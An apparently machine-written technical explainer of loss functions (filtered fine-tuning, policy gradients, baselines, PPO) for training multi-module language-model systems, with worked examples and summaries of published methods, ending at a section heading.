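# Supervised, reinforcement-learning and direct-preference losses for training systems of language models

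## How a system of language models is scored and trained

A compound AI system is a program that combines several parts, such as calls to language models, search tools and code interpreters, to do one task. For example, a language model might write a search query, a search engine might fetch documents for it, and a second call to a language model might write an answer from those documents. To train such a system, developers run it many times on example tasks, score each run, and use the scores to adjust the models' weights, which are the numbers that determine what text a model writes. A loss is a formula that turns the runs and their scores into a single number, and training changes the weights to lower that number. The three main families are supervised, reinforcement-learning and direct-preference losses.

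Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, surveyed 26 methods for improving systems of language models and found "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" used for much the same thing. A module is a part of the system with its own job. A module that calls a language model also has its own prompt, the standing instructions that come before each input.

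### The system as a graph

Lee and colleagues write a system as $\Phi = (G, \mathcal{F})$. $G$ is a directed graph whose nodes are the modules and whose edges show where each module's output goes. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of operations, one for each node: a language-model call, a document search, a run of a code interpreter. Module $i$ takes an input $X_i$ and produces an output

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i).$$

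The parameters $\Theta_i$ are either numerical (chiefly the model's weights) or textual (chiefly the prompt). The input $X_i$ is the outputs of all the modules that currently feed module $i$, joined end to end. These modules can change during a run because an edge can be conditional, with a rule that switches it on or off based on the run so far. The same system may therefore search twice for one question and not at all for another, and it may loop back to a module it has already used.

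Training needs a set of $N$ example queries $q_i$, each with some extra information $m_i$ for marking, such as the correct answer. A metric $\mu$ compares the system's response with that information and returns a number. The goal is the system $\Phi^{*}$ with the highest average score $J$:

$$\Phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Phi} J(\Phi), \qquad J(\Phi) = \frac{\mu(\Phi(q_1), m_1) + \dots + \mu(\Phi(q_N), m_N)}{N}.$$

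As written, the maximum is over everything in $\Phi$, including the prompts and the shape of the graph. In the simplest case for the three families of loss, the graph and prompts stay fixed and only the weights change.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one query can lead to many different runs. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) treats the system as a probability distribution over runs and maximises the expected score, averaged over both queries and random choices. It records each run as a list of module calls, each with the module's identity, input and output. Two runs on the same query can have lists of different lengths, because the program may stop early or call a module again. The score usually depends only on the final output, so the same score has to be used for every text in the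 list.

### Why the score has no gradient

Developers train a single neural network by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through every operation to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. Backpropagation works only if each operation responds smoothly to small changes in its inputs.

A compound system stops being smooth wherever one module passes text to another. A language model's weights determine a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and those probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. But the system then draws a single token. A slight change in the weights might move a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, while the token drawn either stays the same or changes to a different one. The outputs of the search engine that receives the query and the program that marks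 the answer also change in jumps. A small change to the query-writer's weights therefore either leaves the score of a particular run unchanged or makes it jump.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues generalized this in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). Their graphs contain both deterministic steps and random draws, and a random draw blocks the path of derivatives between the weights and the final cost. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling step as zero.

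Gradients can flow between modules if the modules pass vectors instead of text. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose modules pass each other key-value caches, the vectors that a language model computes for tokens it has processed and keeps for reuse. With the model Qwen3-8B, the system's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition was 76.7%, compared with 50.0% both for a single model and for a system that passed text. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is eight problems. The paper's diagram of the method shows training that updates only the last module, while the earlier modules build the cache. The result is therefore better evidence for training a model to use such caches than for sending gradients through the whole chain. Most compound systems still depend on text, because components such as search engines cannot take a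 cache as input.

### What can be differentiated instead

Once a model has written a text, the text is fixed, and one can ask how likely the model was to write exactly that. This probability does vary smoothly with the weights. A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

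$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the text, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\theta$ the weights. If a query has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18 and its log-probability is about −1.71. A log-probability is always zero or negative, and closer to zero means more likely.

A single run's score has no useful gradient, but the average score does, and reinforcement-learning losses use an estimate of that gradient computed from scores and log-probabilities alone. According to Schulman and colleagues, this requires the text's probability to change continuously with the weights, but the score need not change continuously with the text. The score can come from a search engine, a compiler or a person, as long as its value can be observed.

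A small calculation shows how raising or lowering a log-probability changes a model's behaviour. Suppose that at some position a model gives three candidate words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One gradient step of size 1 to raise the log-probability of the second word, applied directly to the raw numbers from which the model computes these probabilities, changes them to about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. The other two fall because the probabilities must add up to one. A step of the same size in the opposite direction gives about 0.68, 0.12 and 0.20. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to the first word, which was already the most likely, whether or not it is a good choice. Lowering the log-probability of a text therefore trains the model to avoid that text without specifying what it should write instead.

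Real training adjusts the weights that produce those raw numbers. The model uses the same weights to write all its other text, so training on a few thousand scored runs can improve its answers to new questions, but it can also disrupt abilities that nobody scored.

For a whole system the log-probabilities add up in the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, factorise the probability of a run into one term for each generated text, given the inputs its module received. For a query-writer, a search engine and an answering module this gives

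$$\log p(\text{run}) = \log p(\text{query} \mid \text{question}) + \log p(\text{passages} \mid \text{query}) + \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, passages}).$$

The search engine has no trainable weights, so the middle term contributes nothing to the gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the same rule as standard practice for models that use tools, where developers mask the tool's output from the loss so that the model does not learn to predict it. The two remaining terms each involve one module's own text, so they can be differentiated without backpropagating from one module into another. This requires training data that includes the intermediate text as well as the final answer.

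### Four kinds of evaluator

An evaluator is anything that scores a run. The simplest is a program that returns pass or fail. It might compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, or check that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as required by the prompt. Such a program takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it only works for tasks where a program can check success.

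Where no such check exists, a language model can act as the judge. Developers prompt it with the task and one or more responses, and it returns either a grade or a verdict on which response is better. In MT-Bench, a well-known chat test, the judge is instructed to answer A, B or a tie and to ignore the order and length of the responses. A rubric makes the judgement more exact. Lambert reproduces one with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first criterion is whether the response names exactly five artifacts. Some of the criteria are hard rules, and others are principles. The judge applies each criterion separately, and the results are combined into a grade.

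A reward model is a language model with a different final layer that returns a single number instead of a next token. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, until the preferred response tends to receive the higher number. Only the difference between the two numbers affects this training, so the scale has no natural zero, and adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the model's preferences unchanged. An outcome reward model instead estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. According to Lambert, general-purpose judges still tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on tests that compare the two.

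People can grade a response, for example from 1 to 5, or rank several responses, most often by choosing between two. Common practice is to train on rankings. In some early work, people marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but only which response they preferred was kept. The preferred response is not necessarily correct, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

The evaluator's output limits the choice of loss. Grades convert easily into rankings. UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, pairs the highest-graded response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-graded one. Rankings are harder to convert into grades because they don't measure how good each response is, so developers who want numbers usually train a reward model on the rankings. All four kinds of evaluator also measure quality imperfectly, which matters more the harder a system is trained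 against them.

### The policy and how far it has moved

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over texts $y$ given an input $x$. Before training begins, developers usually save a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The starting model can already do a great deal, and developers can compare the policy with the copy to see how much of that behaviour training has changed.

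The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, although researchers often call it "KL distance". Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so researchers estimate the divergence by sampling texts from the policy, computing each text's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score, and a larger multiple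 keeps the policy closer to where it began. In a compound system with separate weights for each module, each module has its own reference model.

Training also depends on which model wrote the training texts. On-policy data are runs sampled from the current model, while offline data are runs collected beforehand. (Lambert notes that researchers who train on preferences use "on-policy" more loosely, for texts sampled from the model as it was at the start of preference training.) On-policy data contain the mistakes the model makes now, but every update requires new runs, and each run of a compound system calls every module and tool again. Offline data can be reused, but they become outdated as the models change. In a compound system, this can happen even for a module that has not changed, because once the query-writer improves, the answering module receives passages unlike any in the old runs.

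### The three families of loss

Supervised losses treat the runs that scored well as examples to imitate and raise their log-probability. Reinforcement-learning losses multiply each run's log-probability by a number derived from its score, which makes better-than-average runs more likely and worse-than-average runs less likely. Direct-preference losses take two runs on the same input and widen the gap in log-probability between the better and the worse, measuring both against the reference model. The alternative to numerical scores is written feedback, in which a language model criticises a run and the system's prompts, or even its structure, change in response.

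Ten of the 26 methods that Lee and colleagues surveyed in 2025 train model weights. Five use supervised losses, four use reinforcement learning and two use direct-preference losses. One method is counted twice because it combines supervised training with reinforcement learning.

### Four runs on one question

A query-writing module that feeds an answering module is about the smallest system to which all of this applies. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained one on yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Both modules used the same 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a fixed search tool between them. Each module had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Both modules learned from a single score for the final answer.

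One of their example questions is whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, so the correct answer is "yes". Suppose a system of language models runs four times on this question, and a checking program scores each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0.

| Run | Query | Quality of the query | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mount Tamalpais Mount Diablo state | good | yes | 1 |
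| B | Mount Tamalpais Mount Diablo state | good | no | 0 |
| C | Mount Diablo height | bad | no | 0 |
| D | Tamalpais hiking trails | bad | no | 0 |

Runs A and B share a query, so the search tool returns the same passages in both. Because the answering module samples its words, it gets the answer right in run A and wrong in run B. In runs C and D, the passages are not enough to answer the question, and the answering module guesses wrong. Only the texts and the scores are available in training, not the column for the quality of the query. The query in run B therefore gets the same 0 as the queries in runs C and D, although the same query led to the right answer in run A.

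## Supervised losses, which imitate the runs that scored well

Of the four runs on the mountain question, only run A passed. A supervised loss trains both modules to write what they wrote in run A and leaves out the other three runs. Researchers call this filtered fine-tuning, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### The recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Run the system several times on each training input.
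2. Score every run.
3. Keep the runs that score above a threshold. With a pass-or-fail score, these are the runs that passed.
4. Adjust the weights to minimise the average negative log-probability of the text in the kept runs.

If $K$ is the set of kept runs, and module call $i$ in run $r$ had input $x_i$ and output $y_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{r \in K}\;\sum_{i \in r}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

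The inner sum covers only text that a trained model wrote, so search results appear only among the inputs. Developers use the same loss to train a model on answers that human experts wrote, but here the system wrote the examples and the evaluator picked them.

For the mountain question, $K$ contains only run A. If the query-writer gives its query a probability of 0.4 and the answering module gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.4 - \log 0.5$, or about 1.61. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.87.

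Both texts in run A have weight 1, and every text in runs B, C and D has weight 0. A weight of 0 adds no penalty, but the other runs' probabilities still change because probabilities must add up to one. Run B's query becomes more likely because it is the same as run A's. Run B's answer, "no", becomes less likely because the answering module was given the same passages in run A and wrote "yes". The queries in runs C and D become less likely as the better query, which runs A and B share, becomes more likely.

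### Why imitation raises the score

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation. Let $C$ be the set of outputs that pass on input $x$, and let $p$ be the success rate, which is the total probability of those outputs. The derivation needs one fact from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. It follows that

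$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \in C\big].$$

The fraction in the sum is the probability of output $y$ given that the output passed, so the sum is an average over passing outputs. Filtered fine-tuning estimates that average from the runs it keeps. On average, a small step that makes passing runs more likely raises the logarithm of the success rate. For a compound system, $y$ is the whole run, and its log-probability is the sum of the modules' log-probabilities. The result requires a pass-or-fail score and runs from the current model.

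The logarithm matters when there are many inputs, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $1/p$. An input that the system solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. These weights apply if developers average the passing runs separately for each input. If they instead pool all the kept runs and weight them equally, each input supplies runs in proportion to $p$, which cancels the factor of $1/p$, so training raises the plain average success rate.

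With a limited number of runs per input, sometimes none pass, and the input drops out of that step. Davis and Recht show that the objective is then close to the logarithm of the success rate and approaches it as the number of runs grows. Developers can target the logarithm exactly by sampling until a fixed number of runs pass, but this takes a very long time on hard inputs. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain success rate. They also stress that the model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there are no passing runs to imitate.

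### Reusing old runs

The derivation is exact only for the first update. After that, the kept runs come from an older model, so the average over them is no longer the gradient of the current success rate. Building on earlier work, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes supervised training on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the expected score, which is a weaker guarantee.

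*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a short proof. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that wrote the runs, and let $R$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The current model's expected score $J$ equals an average over the old runs, with each run weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Any positive number $u$ satisfies $u \ge 1 + \log u$, so

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[R\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[R \log \pi_\theta\big] + \text{constant}.$$

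The last expression is the supervised objective. The two sides are equal when the models are the same, but the gap between the sides grows as training proceeds, so a falling loss becomes weaker evidence of a rising score. For example, if the new model makes a run twice as likely, the bound has 1.69 in place of 2. For a run made five times as likely, it has 2.61 in place of 5.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) identifies the target of training on a fixed pool of runs as the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions to one another. With unlimited runs, the trained model would always be right on the training inputs. But a real pool has perhaps a few dozen passing runs per input, and a model that trains on them for many steps starts to memorise their wording. *Tapered Off-Policy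 REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) adds that training only on passing runs keeps the model close to the one that generated them, so developers soon need to sample new runs.

### STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST

In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues (2022) used this loop to train a single model to reason. They showed the model a few worked examples and had it solve many problems step by step. When it got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the model on the solutions it got right, with or without this help, and repeated the process. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, solved too few problems at the outset for the loop to improve it, even on arithmetic.

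Yuan and colleagues' rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) does without the hints. The model answers each problem many times, a checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on them. ReST (2023) and its successor ReST-EM repeat the sampling, each time from the latest model. According to Le Roux and colleagues, these methods differ mainly in which data they include.

DSPy, a Python library for building systems of language models, applies the idea to programs with several modules. According to Lee and colleagues, the library collects demonstrations from runs that scored well. Developers normally put these demonstrations in the prompts, but they can also fine-tune the models' weights on them.

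### SiriuS: one training set for each role

*SiriuS* (Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) trains systems whose modules have fixed roles. On college physics questions, a "physicist" analyses the problem, a "mathematician" works out the quantities, and a "summariser" writes the answer. If the final answer is right, each role's text goes into that role's training set. OpenAI's fine-tuning service then trains a separate copy of the model for each role. Every role in a passing run gets full credit, whether or not it helped. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues address how to divide the credit more finely.

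Few runs pass on hard questions, so Zhao and colleagues also repair failed runs. A critic model receives the question, one role's response and the correct answer, and writes feedback. The role uses this feedback to produce a new response, which the model rephrases to read like a first attempt. The later roles then run again. If the final answer is now right, Zhao and colleagues add the new responses to the training sets of that role and the roles after it.

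The accuracies below compare a single untrained model, an untrained system with assigned roles, and the system after training.

| Model | Task | Single model | Untrained system | SiriuS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Physics | 24.3% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Chemistry | 38.5% | 50.8% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | PubMedQA | 56.4% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Physics | 39.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
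| GPT-4o-mini | Chemistry | 41.5% | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | PubMedQA | 67.4% | 70.6% | 73.4% |

PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical abstracts. One module summarises the abstract and another answers the question. For GPT-3.5-turbo, most of the improvement over a single model came from dividing the work this way, before any training.

Zhao and colleagues report relative gains of 2.86% to 21.88% over the best competing method on each task. Judging from the percentages, the test sets had 107 physics questions and 65 chemistry questions. The smallest gain is therefore one more correct answer than TextGrad, a method that rewrites prompts from written feedback, and the largest is seven more than the untrained system. Every result is a gain, but the physics and chemistry tests are too small to show how large the effect is.

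Training each role on its own data seems to matter. When a single copy of GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on the data for both PubMedQA roles, accuracy was 70.4%, below the untrained system's 71.8%. Another experiment used an actor that answers, a judge that decides whether the answer is right, and a critic that suggests corrections. Each had its own rule for success. The judge had to give accurate verdicts, and the critic had to give feedback that led to a correct second answer. Training raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58.2% to 66.8%. Replacing the trained actor with the untrained one reduced accuracy to 54.4%, below the original 58.2%, which suggests that the trained judge and critic had adapted to the trained actor.

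### Multiagent finetuning: different rules for generators and critics

SiriuS needs the correct answers. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the majority answer at the end of a debate between copies of a model. Three copies, the generators, each answer a question. Three more, the critics, read summaries of the others' responses and write updated answers.

A generator trains on its own first answers that match the majority answer. A critic trains on whole exchanges that end in the majority answer, including those where it corrected a wrong first answer and those where it left a right one alone. A setting $w$ fixes the share of corrections. A critic trained only on corrections might learn to change every answer, and one trained only on agreement might learn to change none.

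Each copy trained on data from only 500 questions. After one round, the system with Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 58.8% on the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The same debate without training scored 53.4%, and a single model scored 45.6%. With standard errors of about 2 points, the 5.4-point gain over untrained debate is only suggestive on its own, but the other three models in the study also gained between 4 and 6 points. Training GPT-3.5 generators without critics gave 50.8%, compared with 60.6% for the full method.

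The method takes a lot of compute because developers have to train and run several models. The experiments with open models used four high-end GPUs, and producing answers took 12 to 24 hours.

### No signal from failed runs

The loss discards three of the four runs on the mountain question, although each took as much computation as run A. If all four had failed, the question would have contributed nothing.

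Le Roux and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to sample 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than training on all the solutions. When they varied the effective share of correct solutions, accuracy was highest at 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%.

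Training on failed runs requires changing the loss. A log-probability can fall without limit, so a model that keeps lowering the probability of old failed runs eventually produces nonsense. Le Roux and colleagues avoid this by shrinking a failed run's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys other methods that learn from failures, including one that trains only by penalising wrong answers and often matches or beats standard reinforcement learning.

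STaR and SiriuS repair some failed runs and use them as training examples, without changing the loss. The evidence that this helps is weak. Without repair, SiriuS's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 74.2% to 73.4% with GPT-3.5-turbo and from 73.4% to 72.2% with GPT-4o-mini, differences of four and six answers out of 500. Repair is also risky because a model given the correct answer can write reasoning that reaches it without justifying it.

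### Right answers for bad reasons

A yes/no question is easy to get right by luck. If the answering module had guessed "yes" in run C, the loss would have trained the query-writer to search for the height of Mount Diablo. Zelikman and colleagues found that tasks that are easy to get right by chance produced many poor explanations, and they left the problem unsolved. Evaluators also pass some wrong answers, which adds more bad runs to the kept set.

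Filtering still helps on average if good intermediate work leads to right answers more often than bad work does. Suppose half the queries are good, and the answering module is right 80% of the time after a good query and 50% of the time after a bad one. Good queries then make up about 62% of the kept set, and the other 38% are bad. If the query-writer learns to match that share and the answering module stays the same, good queries make up about 72% of the next round's kept set. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a similar result for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on the assumption that correct reasoning is more likely to produce a correct answer.

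One reply is to use a graded score and weight each run by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\sum_{r} w(s_r)\,\log \pi_\theta(r),$$

where $s_r$ is the score of run $r$ and $w$ turns scores into weights that are zero or positive. Filtered fine-tuning is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. A judge that also grades the search query could give a lucky run a weight of 0.3 and a sound one a weight of 1. This helps only if the evaluator examines the intermediate text, because a finer grade for the final answer would still miss the bad query.

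The choice of zero for the scores also matters. If the weights are grades from 1 to 5, the loss trains the model to imitate even a run graded 1, at a fifth of the strength of a run graded 5. Adding 5 to every grade raises that fraction to three fifths. Reward models' scores have no natural zero, so developers have to choose one before using the scores as weights.

Qin and Springenberg weight each run by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the reference model is, which tightens the lower bound. They also extend the method to data with graded quality scores. The method reached 66.7% on the 2024 AIME competition, or 20 of 30 problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared this loss with its own, which limits how far each update can move the model. The proximal loss did better in the end.

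### Easy inputs crowd out hard ones

An input that the system solves nine times in ten supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves once in ten. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of which were hard for the model. The checker passed 7,961 distinct answers, but only 595, about 7%, were for hard problems. Training only on problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed did not help.

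Averaging separately over each input's passing runs restores the weight of $1/p$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method on this change. In practice, the method also subtracts the average over all runs, which gives failed runs a small negative weight, so it is no longer purely supervised. They trained two models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four problem sets. In seven of the eight cases, the trained model was more likely than the original to get at least one right answer in many attempts. Models trained with GRPO tended to fall behind the original on this measure when given many attempts.

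Balancing cannot create examples for an input when none of its runs pass. With 16 runs per input, an input that the system solves 1% of the time has a passing run in only about 15% of batches, so it gets about 15% of the intended weight. *SERA* (2026) gives more runs to inputs with low success rates, up to 64 each, while keeping the total number of runs the same.

Le Roux and colleagues tried a blunter rule, keeping only the first correct solution to each problem and filling the rest of the training set with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The gain may not come from balancing alone, because the rule changed the share of wrong solutions as well as the balance between problems. The rule worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

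### Variety shrinks over rounds

The loss does not favour one right answer over another, since its target keeps right answers in the same proportions as before training. Kruszewski and colleagues tested a range of losses, from one with this target to one close to reinforcement learning, on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Models trained with the losses closest to the supervised one proved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each, while those trained with the losses closest to reinforcement learning were the most reliable on a single attempt.

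Variety shrinks because each round keeps a limited number of runs. Suppose 2% of a model's passing runs on some input use an unusual method. If a round keeps 20 passing runs on that input, there is about a 67% chance that none of them uses the method. Training on those runs then makes the method rarer, so the next round is even less likely to include it.

In Subramaniam and colleagues' experiments, a single model that trained on its own debates peaked after one round and then got worse, while its responses became more alike. When copies of a model were trained as separate generators and critics, each on different text, their responses stayed varied. Between the first and fifth rounds, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral.

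Sampling fresh runs from the current model solves the problem of outdated data. Chaudhry found that three rounds of fresh sampling improved accuracy by 3.2 points over a single round and closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. Zhao and colleagues gained less than one point from an extra round. But fresh runs do not bring back methods that the model has stopped using, and if the same model also judges the runs, it can repeat its own errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) addresses this risk by having several copies of a model work together and then training the model on what they achieve jointly. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* also trains on debate, but with reinforcement learning instead of a supervised loss. It found that debate gives a richer training signal than a single round of majority voting.

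## Reinforcement-learning losses, which weight each run by its score

Reinforcement-learning losses usually give failed runs negative weights, rather than the zero weight they get in filtered fine-tuning, so runs B, C and D on the mountain question also contribute to training. The weights come from a formula for the gradient of the expected score.

### The policy gradient

On an input $x$, the expected score adds up every possible output's score $s(y)$, multiplied by its probability:

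$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Rewriting the gradient of each probability in terms of its logarithm, as in the derivation for filtered fine-tuning, gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

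The last expression is an average over the model's own runs. Developers can estimate it by sampling some runs, multiplying the gradient of each run's log-probability by the run's score, and averaging. This estimator, called REINFORCE, is correct on average. But it has high variance, meaning that individual estimates differ widely, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

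If the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, failed runs get zero weight, and the estimate is the same as for filtered fine-tuning on a pool of fresh runs. The two methods differ once developers subtract a baseline from the score.

### Why a baseline helps

A baseline is a number $b$ that developers subtract from every score. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the extra term averages to zero:

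$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument works for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output.

Subtracting a good baseline from the score reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of passing, and currently passes 25% of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a fail. Without a baseline, a passing run contributes 0.75 and a failing run 0, which gives an average of 0.1875 and a variance of 0.105. With a baseline of 0.25, the contributions are 0.5625 and 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance is 0.047, less than half as large.

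A baseline helps more with reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Without a baseline, adding 5 to every score in this example would raise the variance to about 6.2. If the baseline is the average score, it would also rise by 5, and the variance would stay the same.

The score minus the baseline is the run's advantage. A simple baseline is the average score of several runs on the same input. Strictly, this average depends on the run itself, so the proof above does not apply directly. An alternative is the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$, the average of the other runs' scores. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two differ only by a constant factor. With $G$ runs,

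$$s_i - \text{mean}(s) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(s_i - b_i).$$

With four runs the factor is 3/4, which a slightly larger step size cancels out.

### PPO: limited updates and a learned baseline

Sampling runs is expensive, so developers want to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the runs come from an older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the plain loss often change the policy destructively. Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tracks how much the probability of each action has changed. For a language model, an action is usually a token, and the ratio is

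$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. This limits how hard one batch can push down the text of failed runs.

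Taking the minimum lets training correct a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has a positive advantage but its ratio has fallen to 0.5. The clipped term is constant at that ratio, so it has no gradient. The minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still raise the token's probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested these choices on seven simulated robot tasks with small neural networks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39 because the score on one task was far below 0. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74.

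PPO's baseline is a value function $V$, a second network that predicts the final score from the text so far. The usual formula for the advantage combines successive predictions:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

Here $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ is any score given at that token. The discount $\gamma$ is commonly 1 for language models, and $\lambda$ is set between 0 and 1. If the only score comes at the end, $\lambda = 1$ gives the final score minus $V_t$, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the change in the prediction from one token to the next. A good value function could therefore help with run B. If the predicted score rose from 0.25 to 0.6 during the good query, the query would earn positive credit at $\lambda = 0$, even though the run later failed.

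### GRPO: a group of runs in place of the value function

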